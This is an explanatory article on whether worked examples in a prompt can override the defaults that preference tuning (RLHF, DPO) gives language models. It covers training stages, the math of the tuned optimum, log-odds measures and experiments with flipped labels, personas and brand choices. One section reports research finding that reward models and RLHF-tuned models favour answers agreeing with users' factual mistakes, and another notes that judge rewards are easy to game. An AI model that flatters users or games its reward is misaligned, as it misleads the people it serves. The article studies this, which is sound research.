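# Whether examples in a prompt can override the default behaviour that preference tuning gives a language model

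## Defaults, preference tuning and examples in the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually apply preference tuning before releasing one as an assistant. They collect comparisons between answers to the same request, judged by people or other models, and train the model towards the preferred answers. This gives the model defaults, which are the answers it tends to produce when the prompt contains no examples. A user who wants something else can put a few worked examples in the prompt. These work against the default without changing the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The question is whether the examples can override the default, and under what conditions.

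Suppose a shop owner wants one-line replies to customers. The prompt contains six earlier questions, each with a reply of under ten words. For instance, the reply to "Do you ship to Norway?" is "Yes, it takes about a week." The model answers a seventh question correctly and politely, but it follows its default of writing long replies rather than the six examples, and produces three paragraphs with a bulleted list of delivery options.

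Preference tuning is an obvious possible cause of the long answers in the shop owner's case. Preference models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would choose, often favour the longer one even when the extra text adds little. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that this happens because long answers in the training data also tend to be thorough, so the models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the same effect in its review of earlier work on wordy chatbots. But there are other possible explanations. The shop owner's model may have learned to give long answers at a different stage of training, or the layout of the prompt may have made the six replies look like background material instead of a pattern to follow. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how models produce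 answers and how developers train them.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the process, the model adds one token, then uses the extended text to predict the next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

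$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36.

The instructions, examples and question all come before the answer, so they are all part of $x$. Training changes the function that turns $x$ into probabilities, while a prompt changes only $x$. The shop owner is trying to change the input to get a result that a developer would normally get by changing the function.

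### The training stages

The usual order of training is pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and then further reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of this process, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. For Olmo 3, this was as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but has not yet been tuned to behave as an assistant. The Olmo team followed pretraining with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. The model still counts as a base model because its only objective was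 to predict text, but some of that text already showed requests and answers. Comparisons between base and tuned models therefore can't assume that the base model has never seen such examples.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, continues training the model on requests paired with example answers. The Olmo 3 Instruct models, the non-reasoning branch of the family, were trained on about 2.15 million prompts at this stage, covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, among many other areas. The training objective is still prediction, but normally only the answer tokens count towards it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes a post-training recipe with 44.5 billion tokens of instruction data, of which 27 billion counted. The rest were user messages, system messages and tool output.

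Researchers disagree about what instruction tuning contributes. *Controllable AI* (2026) presents it as drawing out and formatting abilities that the base model already has, while Chang and colleagues insist that it builds capability and is more than a warm-up. The dispute matters less for defaults, because every example answer used in instruction tuning has a length, a tone and a layout, and a model that learns to reproduce the answers learns those too. A model could therefore become long-winded before any preference tuning takes place.

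Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers instead of single example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the language model's weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. In their standard forms, both methods also keep the model close to a fixed reference model, and an exact formula describes the resulting balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the reference.

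The word "preference" can mislead, because many of the pairs in the Olmo 3 data did not depend on anyone's judgement. The team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, assuming that the large model's answer would be better. For other pairs, a language model judged the answers. Both methods introduced a bias towards length, since larger models write longer answers and model judges tend to prefer them. To limit this bias, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn data so that the two answers in a pair differed by at most 100 tokens. Where developers do not correct for length, a model can learn to write longer answers as well as better ones, which is one possible explanation for the shop owner's three paragraphs.

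Training usually ends with further reinforcement learning, often with rewards that a program can check. For a mathematics question, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. For code, the program runs tests. For open-ended chat, however, the Olmo team had a language model score each answer between 0 and 1, so a judge's preferences influenced the training a second time.

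*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, points out that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reward an attempt the model never makes. If tuning mostly moves probability around among answers that were already possible, the answers it disfavours may survive with a low probability, which examples in the prompt could then raise. This is a reason to think overriding a default is possible, but it isn't evidence of how often it happens.

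Developers also don't all follow the usual order. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the common pattern as instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO typically after instruction tuning. Chang and colleagues instead ran six reinforcement learning stages between instruction tuning and RLHF, which came last. They reasoned that a judge's opinion of open-ended answers is the easiest reward for a model to game, so the model should spend the least time training on it. The small model in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) was likewise trained on chat and style in the final stage. Some developers leave human preferences out of reinforcement learning altogether. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage that replaces RLHF with programmatic checks alone, and according to *What Broke & Why*, work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning.

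A tuned model is a model after all its post-training, whatever that included. If a tuned model resists examples that its base model follows, something in post-training is responsible, but comparing the two models does not identify which stage. Attributing the resistance to preference tuning requires comparing the model just before that stage with the model just after it.

### Examples in the prompt

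Researchers call a worked example of an input and its answer a demonstration, and they call the effect of demonstrations in-context learning. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition. With demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_K$, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and a new input $x$, the model draws its answer $\hat{y}$ from

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid d_1, d_2, \dots, d_K, x)$$

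For the shop owner, $K$ is six. "Learning" is slightly too strong a word for this, because the model has the same probabilities as before once the demonstrations are no longer in the prompt.

It is also unclear what the demonstrations do. Türkoğlu notes that the researchers who tested the early model GPT-3 in this way left open whether the examples taught it new tasks or helped it recognise tasks from its training. A distinction in *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) matters more here. Sometimes demonstrations draw out an ability, as when a few translated sentences get a base model to translate. The right answer is not in doubt, so the examples only have to make the task clear. In other cases many kinds of answer are possible, and the model has to use the examples to work out which kind a particular source produces. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability in-context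 steerability, and a model could be poor at it while being good at using examples for translation. The shop owner's problem depends on this ability, because the model can already write a seven-word reply and the examples have to make that reply the likely one.

The format of the demonstrations also matters. A base model receives them as plain text, with each question labelled "Question:" and each reply labelled "Answer:". The new question comes last, followed by an empty "Answer:" for the model to fill in. The most natural continuation of this document is another answer like the earlier ones.

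An assistant's chat format looks different to the user but is still a single run of text. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used software library, explains that every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. The chat format adds special markers that show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The three common roles are system, for general directions, user, for requests, and assistant, for the model's own messages. A final marker opens the assistant's next message. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers differ between models, even those that share a base, and using the wrong ones can make a model's answers much worse.

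The same examples can be put into a chat in several ways. *Chat Templates*, a guide to the model-testing program lm-evaluation-harness, describes a setting that makes each example question a user message and each example answer an assistant message, so that the new question appears as the latest turn in what looks like a conversation. The program can also include the examples without splitting them into separate turns. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) lists four positions for a block of examples: the start or end of either the system message or the user's message.

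These layouts contain the same six short replies, but alternating turns present them as the model's own earlier answers, while a block inside the user's message presents them as something the user has quoted. A model with a lot of chat training might well treat the two differently, so an experimenter who gives the base model plain text and the tuned model a chat has changed both the model and the format.

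### Measuring the pull of a default

Percentages are a poor way to measure how far examples have moved a model. Researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of its alternative. For short against long replies, using the natural logarithm,

$$L = \ln \frac{p(\text{short})}{p(\text{long})}$$

Suppose that without examples the model writes a short reply 10% of the time and a long one 90%. The odds of a short reply are 1 to 9, and $L$ is about −2.2. If six examples raise short replies to 50%, $L$ is 0 and the model favours neither length. This is removal of the default. If they raise short replies to 90%, $L$ is about +2.2 and the model reliably follows the examples against its default. This is reversal, and only reversal counts as an override.

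Log-odds also show changes that a user would miss. Suppose a model has a stronger default and writes a short reply 1% of the time, so that $L$ is about −4.6. Examples that raise this rate to 10% increase $L$ by 2.4, slightly more than half of the increase needed to reach 50%. A user who sees one reply will most likely still get a long one and conclude that the examples did nothing.

When the answer is a single label, an experimenter can read its probability directly from a model that makes its probabilities available. A vast number of different texts count as short replies, so the practical way to estimate the probability of a short reply is to generate many replies and count how many are short.

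### Three kinds of default

So far, "default" has meant anything a model tends to do without examples. That definition is too broad, because experiments in this area have covered at least three different kinds of default.

Some defaults concern what words and labels mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) calls these semantic priors and contrasts them with the pairing of inputs and labels in the demonstrations. Normally the two agree, and favourable film reviews are labelled "positive". With flipped labels, every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative", and a model that follows the demonstrations must label the next favourable review "negative" too. The paper also uses labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", where the model can learn only from the demonstrations which label goes with which kind of review.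 A model learns most of what "positive" means in pretraining, so this kind of default exists before any tuning. Tuning might strengthen it, but a model's failure to follow flipped labels is not in itself evidence about preference tuning.

Other defaults concern which of several acceptable answers a model gives. The shop owner's long reply was one acceptable answer. There are also many acceptable ways to write an email, and Sorensen and colleagues use the case of a user who wants one in the user's own style. Similarly, when a model predicts how a particular person would answer a survey question on the four-day week, strong agreement and strong disagreement are both acceptable answers, and the examples have to show which one fits this person. Preference tuning acts most directly on defaults of this kind, since it consists of choosing between answers.

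A model also has a default character, which includes the name it gives itself, its manner and the values it professes. Developers set some of this deliberately. The instruction data for the Olmo 3 reasoning models included 290 prompts about the model's identity, among more than two million others, and before training the larger model the team removed answers in which a model identified itself as something other than Olmo. A user can also explicitly ask for a different character. In one sample from Hugging Face's guide, a system message tells the chatbot to talk like a pirate, and the model answers in dialect. The sample doesn't show whether example replies in a pirate's voice would have the same effect without that instruction, or how much they would change the model's character beyond its voice.

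Examples may not change all of these defaults equally easily. A flipped label is very clear evidence because it directly contradicts the default, but the model learned that default from an enormous amount of text. A short reply is weaker evidence, because even a long-winded writer is sometimes brief, but the training text presumably includes plenty of brief writers, so the model has less to unlearn. A few sample replies show only a few of a character's traits, and the model has to supply the rest. Success with film-review labels is therefore weak evidence that examples can change length or tone, and even weaker evidence that they can change character.

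## How preference tuning shifts what a model says by default

Preference tuning uses choices between pairs of answers to change the probability of every answer a model could give. The training objective can turn judges' slight preference for one kind of answer into a model that almost always gives it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the RLHF objective, so the same formula describes the ideal result of both methods.

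### From comparisons to a tuned model

RLHF usually begins with an instruction-tuned model, which generates two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. A judge picks one. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the judge's choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

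The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. If the gap between the two rewards is 0, judges split evenly. They choose the higher-reward answer 57% of the time if the gap is 0.3, and 95% of the time if it is 3. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, but maximising the score alone would be risky. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and the language model could drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which this stage began. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the objective is

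$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a low $\beta$ lets the model move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same reward.

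For any one prompt, the best solution has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. This solution follows because the objective equals $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

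DPO aims at the same solution but skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, as $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. This leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

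$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each training step makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one, with a stronger adjustment for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

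### How a slight preference becomes a strong default

Dividing the ideal probability of one answer, $a$, by that of another, $b$, removes $Z$ again. Taking logarithms then gives the change in log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

Tuning shifts the log-odds between two replies by their reward gap divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference model splits its probability 60:40 between a long reply and a short one, the long reply's reward is 0.3 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-odds of the long reply start at 0.41, and tuning adds 0.3/0.1, or 3, to reach 3.41. This gives odds of about 30 to 1, or a split of about 97:3.

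The judges in this case were close to indifferent, since a gap of 0.3 means that they chose the long reply 57% of the time. The small $\beta$ does the rest. Dividing by 0.1 amounts to raising the judges' odds to the tenth power before multiplying them by the reference odds. From the same 60:40 start, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, the ideal result changes quickly with the judges' lean:

| Judges choose the long reply | Reward gap | Model gives the long reply after tuning |
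|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 77% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 92% |
| 57% | 0.30 | 97% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 99% |

A higher $\beta$ weakens the effect. At 0.5, the judges who choose the long reply 57% of the time would move the model only from 60% long replies to 73%. A model that starts with fewer long replies also ends with fewer, but the shift can still be large. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same judges would take a model from 10% long replies to 69%.

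The judges' preference also has to be consistent. If they like long replies to some questions and short replies to very similar ones, the reward model can't learn a general preference for either length. If their preference is the same on every subject, the reward model can apply it to prompts that no judge saw.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from the formula that with $\beta$ as low as 0.001, the ideal solution is practically a single answer, even though the objective includes a penalty that many developers rely on to preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. The formula also implies that two answers with equal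 rewards keep the same relative odds as in the reference model at any $\beta$, so a leaning that the judges neither reward nor punish stays the same.

For the shop owner, tuning has lowered the prior log-odds of a short reply from −0.41 to −3.41. To reach even odds, the six examples must now raise the log-odds more than eight times as far as before. This comparison assumes that tuning hasn't changed how the model responds to examples, which is a separate question.

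Real training only approximates the ideal result. With DPO, if judges compare the same two answers many times and split 57:43, the loss is lowest when the log-odds have moved by about 3, as in the worked case. But if the pair appears once, with one winner, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the log-odds move further towards the winner. The length of training and the effect of the other pairs then limit the shift.

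The shop owner also cares about short replies in general, and a group's average reward doesn't always predict whether tuning will make that group more likely. A result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) implies that tuning changes the odds between two groups of answers by the ratio of their average values of $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the paper's $\beta$. A few high-reward answers can dominate that average. Suppose every short reply has a reward of 0, nine in ten long replies have −0.1, and the remaining long replies have 0.5. Long replies have a lower average reward, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, tuning multiplies their odds relative to short replies by about 15.

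### What judges tend to reward

Reward gaps can come from an answer's length or from its agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

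They then drew several answers per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, which applies the reward without any training. Drawing more answers made the kept one more likely to repeat the user's mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. After RLHF, the model agreed with mistakes more often overall than the instruction-tuned version did, although the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The outsized influence of a few top-scoring answers may explain this increase, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

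Judges also seem to prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. Zhang and colleagues model this by adding $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly judges prefer familiar text. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

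With this reward, the ideal solution raises the reference probabilities to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. Familiarity therefore multiplies the existing log-odds, whereas an ordinary reward gap adds to them. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, a 60:40 split between equally good answers becomes 69:31. Familiarity alone can only strengthen a preference the reference model already has, so reversing that preference requires some other reward gap.

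The estimates of $\alpha$ can't be used directly in that formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Raters may have found the more predictable answers clearer, which would be a good reason to call them helpful.

Models that act as judges show a similar tendency. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judges seemed to prefer their own writing but turned out to prefer text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model prefers predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Any such preference was therefore probably mostly present before post-training.

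### Where answers lose their variety

A model's repeated answers to one prompt become more alike during post-training, as expected if preference tuning concentrates probability on a few answers, but preference tuning is only partly responsible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

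In the reasoning branch, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, which left less for DPO to remove, and DPO took another 4%. In the Instruct branch, the model had lost 38% by the end of instruction tuning, and DPO took another 23%. Both branches ended with a little over a third of the original diversity. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between the branches to their training data, because the example answers for the reasoning branch came from two teacher models and those for Instruct came from a wider range. When the Olmo team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without instruction tuning or DPO, the resulting models kept 93% of its diversity on average.

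Instruction tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either more or less varied than the human text they should match, and that supervised training can correct both errors. Losing variety doesn't always hurt the user, because some of it was variety in mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the narrowing they had measured remained on one set of coding problems, and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

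A prompt can bring back some of the diversity that tuning suppressed. When Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several responses with a probability for each, rather than one response, they recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. This suggests that tuned models can still give many of the answers that tuning made less likely. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't restore diversity on their own, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which had almost no effect on diversity.

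### Defaults traced through the stages

Loss of variety shows that probability has concentrated on some answers, but identifying them requires following particular answers from one stage to the next. Parikh (2026) did this for brand recommendations in *How Language Models Learn Taste*. Across 102 models, the usual answer was Nike when Parikh asked them to name a running shoe brand. It was Brooks when Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick. The brand picked most often differed from the brand named most often in 26 of 42 product categories.

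Much of this difference already existed in base models. Tülu 3 8B is an open model that, like Olmo, has a published version for each training stage. Its base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Asking for a recommendation instead of a name moved the base model's log-odds towards the picked brand by 1.76. This shift was 1.71 after instruction tuning and 2.47 after DPO, so DPO enlarged a difference that came mostly from pretraining.

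To compare the stages on the same choice, Parikh gave each version a three-brand list containing the commonly named brand and the commonly picked one, and read the probability of each as the model's choice. The table gives the picked brand's share against the named brand, averaged over the 26 categories:

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | Change at DPO, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
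| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning after DPO barely changed the shares. The comparison between the versions just before and just after DPO is also the cleanest in the table, because Parikh used the chat format for every version except the base models, which got plain text. Even the largest change, from 52% to about 76%, is only about 1.1 in log-odds if one treats the average as a single choice, well below the shift of 3 in the worked case.

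The probabilities don't always match what a user would see. In a related test on Olmo 3 7B, Parikh had the model choose from lists that its instruction-tuned version had written. When Parikh calculated the picked brand's share from probabilities, it rose from 37% to 51% at the DPO stage, but in sampled answers it rose only from 34% to 36%. The sampled share reached 42% after reinforcement learning. All three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe.

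The models cannot have learned these choices directly from judges' opinions of brands. In 260,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs, Parikh found only three requests for a recommendation where the preferred answer led with the brand the model picked, and one where the rejected answer did. The models may instead have absorbed a judge's broader taste. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and DPO moved Tülu 3 towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14), though Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. A similar test on the Olmo models, whose data had no single judge, found no clear movement.

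A preference for familiar text doesn't obviously explain the results either. It should favour the obvious brands, but DPO tended to boost brands that the base model was less likely to name, though the correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.23). This doesn't rule familiarity out, because a brand can be an unusual answer to "name a brand" and still be a typical ending for a recommendation.

DPO also changes how models write. Peng, Jing and colleagues (*Not X, but When*, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers, and more than half of the uses that the researchers classified were correct but unnecessary. They then ran 1,061 Chinese prompts through successive versions of open models. In Tülu 3, instruction tuning added 0.0187 uses per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.154. In OLMo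 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, instruction tuning added 0.0767 and DPO added 0.124.

These amounts are small. Tülu 3's increase at DPO is about one extra use per 65,000 characters, and most of the open models used the construction less often than the human writers did. The figures for instruction tuning are also sensitive to which answers are counted. Leaving out answers cut off by the length limit turns OLMo 2's increase at that stage into a decrease.

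Reward models' preferences are a plausible cause of the rise at DPO. Peng and colleagues compared original sentences with versions reordered as "Y, not X", keeping only pairs with equal scores for general quality. Excluding ties, three of the five reward models favoured the original in 73 to 78% of cases, a fourth was nearly neutral, and the fifth tended to favour the reordered version. The preference data provide weaker evidence. Among almost 272,000 pairs in Tülu 3's data, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction. Preferred answers in OLMo 2's data also used it more often, but neither dataset showed a clear difference after Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text. Identifying which comparisons caused the rise would require retraining the models on altered preference data.

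### Biases that barely moved

Preference tuning barely changes some defaults. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured how language models judge speakers of African American English and Standard American English. To test for covert bias, they placed tweets in a frame that doesn't mention race, such as "He says '…'. He is", and compared the probabilities of different personality traits as the next word between the two dialects. To test for overt bias, they used explicit racial terms instead.

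Researchers trained the Llama 3 8B base model with DPO and two related methods, mainly on public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Before and after training with each method, the model covertly associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. Longer training and other preference datasets made little difference, and a second base model, Mistral 7B, also kept its own covert pattern. Overt associations changed more easily than covert ones.

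On pairs of tweets with the same meaning, DPO changed the covert trait scores, which are differences in log-probability, by an average of 0.175. This changes the ratio of probabilities by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 20 in the worked case. When Barnhart and colleagues applied instruction tuning before DPO, DPO changed the scores by an average of only 0.053.

The log-odds formula may explain why the dialect default didn't change. If the judges' choices contain no information about which trait should follow a quoted tweet, the reward gap is close to zero and the reference odds barely change. This can't be a general rule, because recommendations changed in the brand study even though the preference data contained almost no brands. Recommendations may have changed because requests for them resemble the requests in preference data, while the dialect test measures how a model completes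 a sentence. No experiment has compared the two directly.

The training method may also have limited the change. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and they note that training the whole network might have influenced the biases more. Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own tuned version, had much more post-training of several kinds and showed a different covert pattern. Its associations varied less with how favourable a trait was, but it linked the vast majority of traits more strongly with Standard American English.

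## How experiments test whether examples override a default

To test whether examples override a default, an experimenter needs examples that contradict the default and a score that shows which one the model followed. The choice of examples and score affects the result, as do details of the prompt unrelated to preference tuning.

### Ways of setting examples against a default

Flipping the labels on the examples contradicts the default most directly. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues showed models 16 examples of each label, followed by a new item, and swapped a growing share of the example labels. When there are two labels, the examples support the default if none are swapped, carry no information if half are swapped, because the labels are then effectively random, and contradict the default completely if all are swapped.

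A model can fail to follow flipped labels because it keeps using their usual meanings or because it can't learn any pairing from examples. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" help distinguish these causes. If a model learns those but doesn't follow flipped labels, the default is the more likely obstacle. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, used "A" and "B" as labels and tried both assignments to check that the models had no preference. They also showed models private messages written by two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one, a pairing that no model could have learned in training.

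Another design uses one person's answers as the examples. Sorensen and colleagues gave models a task description and a series of answers from the same person, then scored their predictions of the next answer. They tested up to 21 examples in their World Values Survey task. The person's answers don't systematically oppose the default, since most people agree with it on some questions. A model could predict a typical person well while ignoring the examples, so the useful measure is how much its predictions improve as examples are added.

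*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples could override a model's default character. It used 1,000 statements for each persona, such as a narcissist, and asked the model whether it would say each one. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that had just learned to agree more often would match the persona only half the time. The prompt presented up to 128 earlier answers as chat turns.

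Because Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours they expected examples to bring out within that limit, their success rate is a poor guide to defaults in general. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was already fully tuned, so the test can't show which training stage produced the default.

To find the stage, researchers run the same test on successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, as Parikh did with brand recommendations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this with models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Any of the designs above can be repeated on checkpoints if the developer has released them.

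### Removal and reversal

Suppose a test has 100 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, and a model labels 90 of them correctly when the examples have their normal labels. The experimenter then flips every example label.

| Effect of the flipped examples | Accuracy against the original labels | Agreement with the examples |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 90% | 10% |
| Removal | 50% | 50% |
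| Complete reversal | 10% | 90% |

Complete reversal gives only 90% agreement with the flipped labels because the model misreads ten of the 100 reviews. If it mistakes an unfavourable review for a favourable one, following the flipped examples leads it to answer "negative", which is the original label. Accuracy of 30% on the original labels and 70% agreement with the flipped ones would be a partial reversal. But with only 100 items, random guessing can easily give anywhere from 40% to 60%, so 45% accuracy would be weak evidence of reversal.

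Published papers differ in which labels they score answers against. Wei, Lu and colleagues used the original labels, so a low score means that the model followed the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) uses the flipped labels, so a high score means that the model followed the examples. With two labels, 20% in the first paper is equivalent to 80% in the second.

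A score of 50% can also result from different behaviours. The model might assign both labels equal probability on every review, which is removal in the strict sense. It might answer "negative" every time, or keep to its default on half of the reviews and follow the examples on the rest. The probabilities it assigns to the labels can distinguish these cases.

### Why the measures can disagree

Greedy accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most probable answer is correct. When the test concerns one person's opinions, "correct" means the answer that the person gave. This measure ignores how probable the answer was, whereas log-likelihood depends on exactly that. Researchers usually report log-likelihood as a loss, where lower is better:

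$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i)$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer on item $i$. Suppose two versions of a model predict the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on every question and get 70 right, but the earlier version always gives its choice a probability of 70%, while the later version always gives 99%.

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
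|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average probability of the correct answer | 58% | 70% |
| Loss | 0.61 | 1.39 |

Although the later version has a better average probability, it is no more accurate and has more than twice the loss. Each of its 30 confident mistakes has a loss of 4.6, so its overall loss is higher than the 0.69 a coin flip would give. A user who sees only the top answer would notice no difference between the versions, but someone who relied on the probabilities would.

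Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with fully tuned ones on tasks that included predicting a person's judgements about which numbers belong together. On this task, the tuned version of Qwen3 14B was slightly more accurate than the base model (71.0% against 69.8%), but its loss was higher (1.28 against 0.70), and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about four times as large. A higher loss therefore doesn't establish that a tuned model has ignored the examples, because it may have used them about as well as the base model but been overconfident in its predictions.

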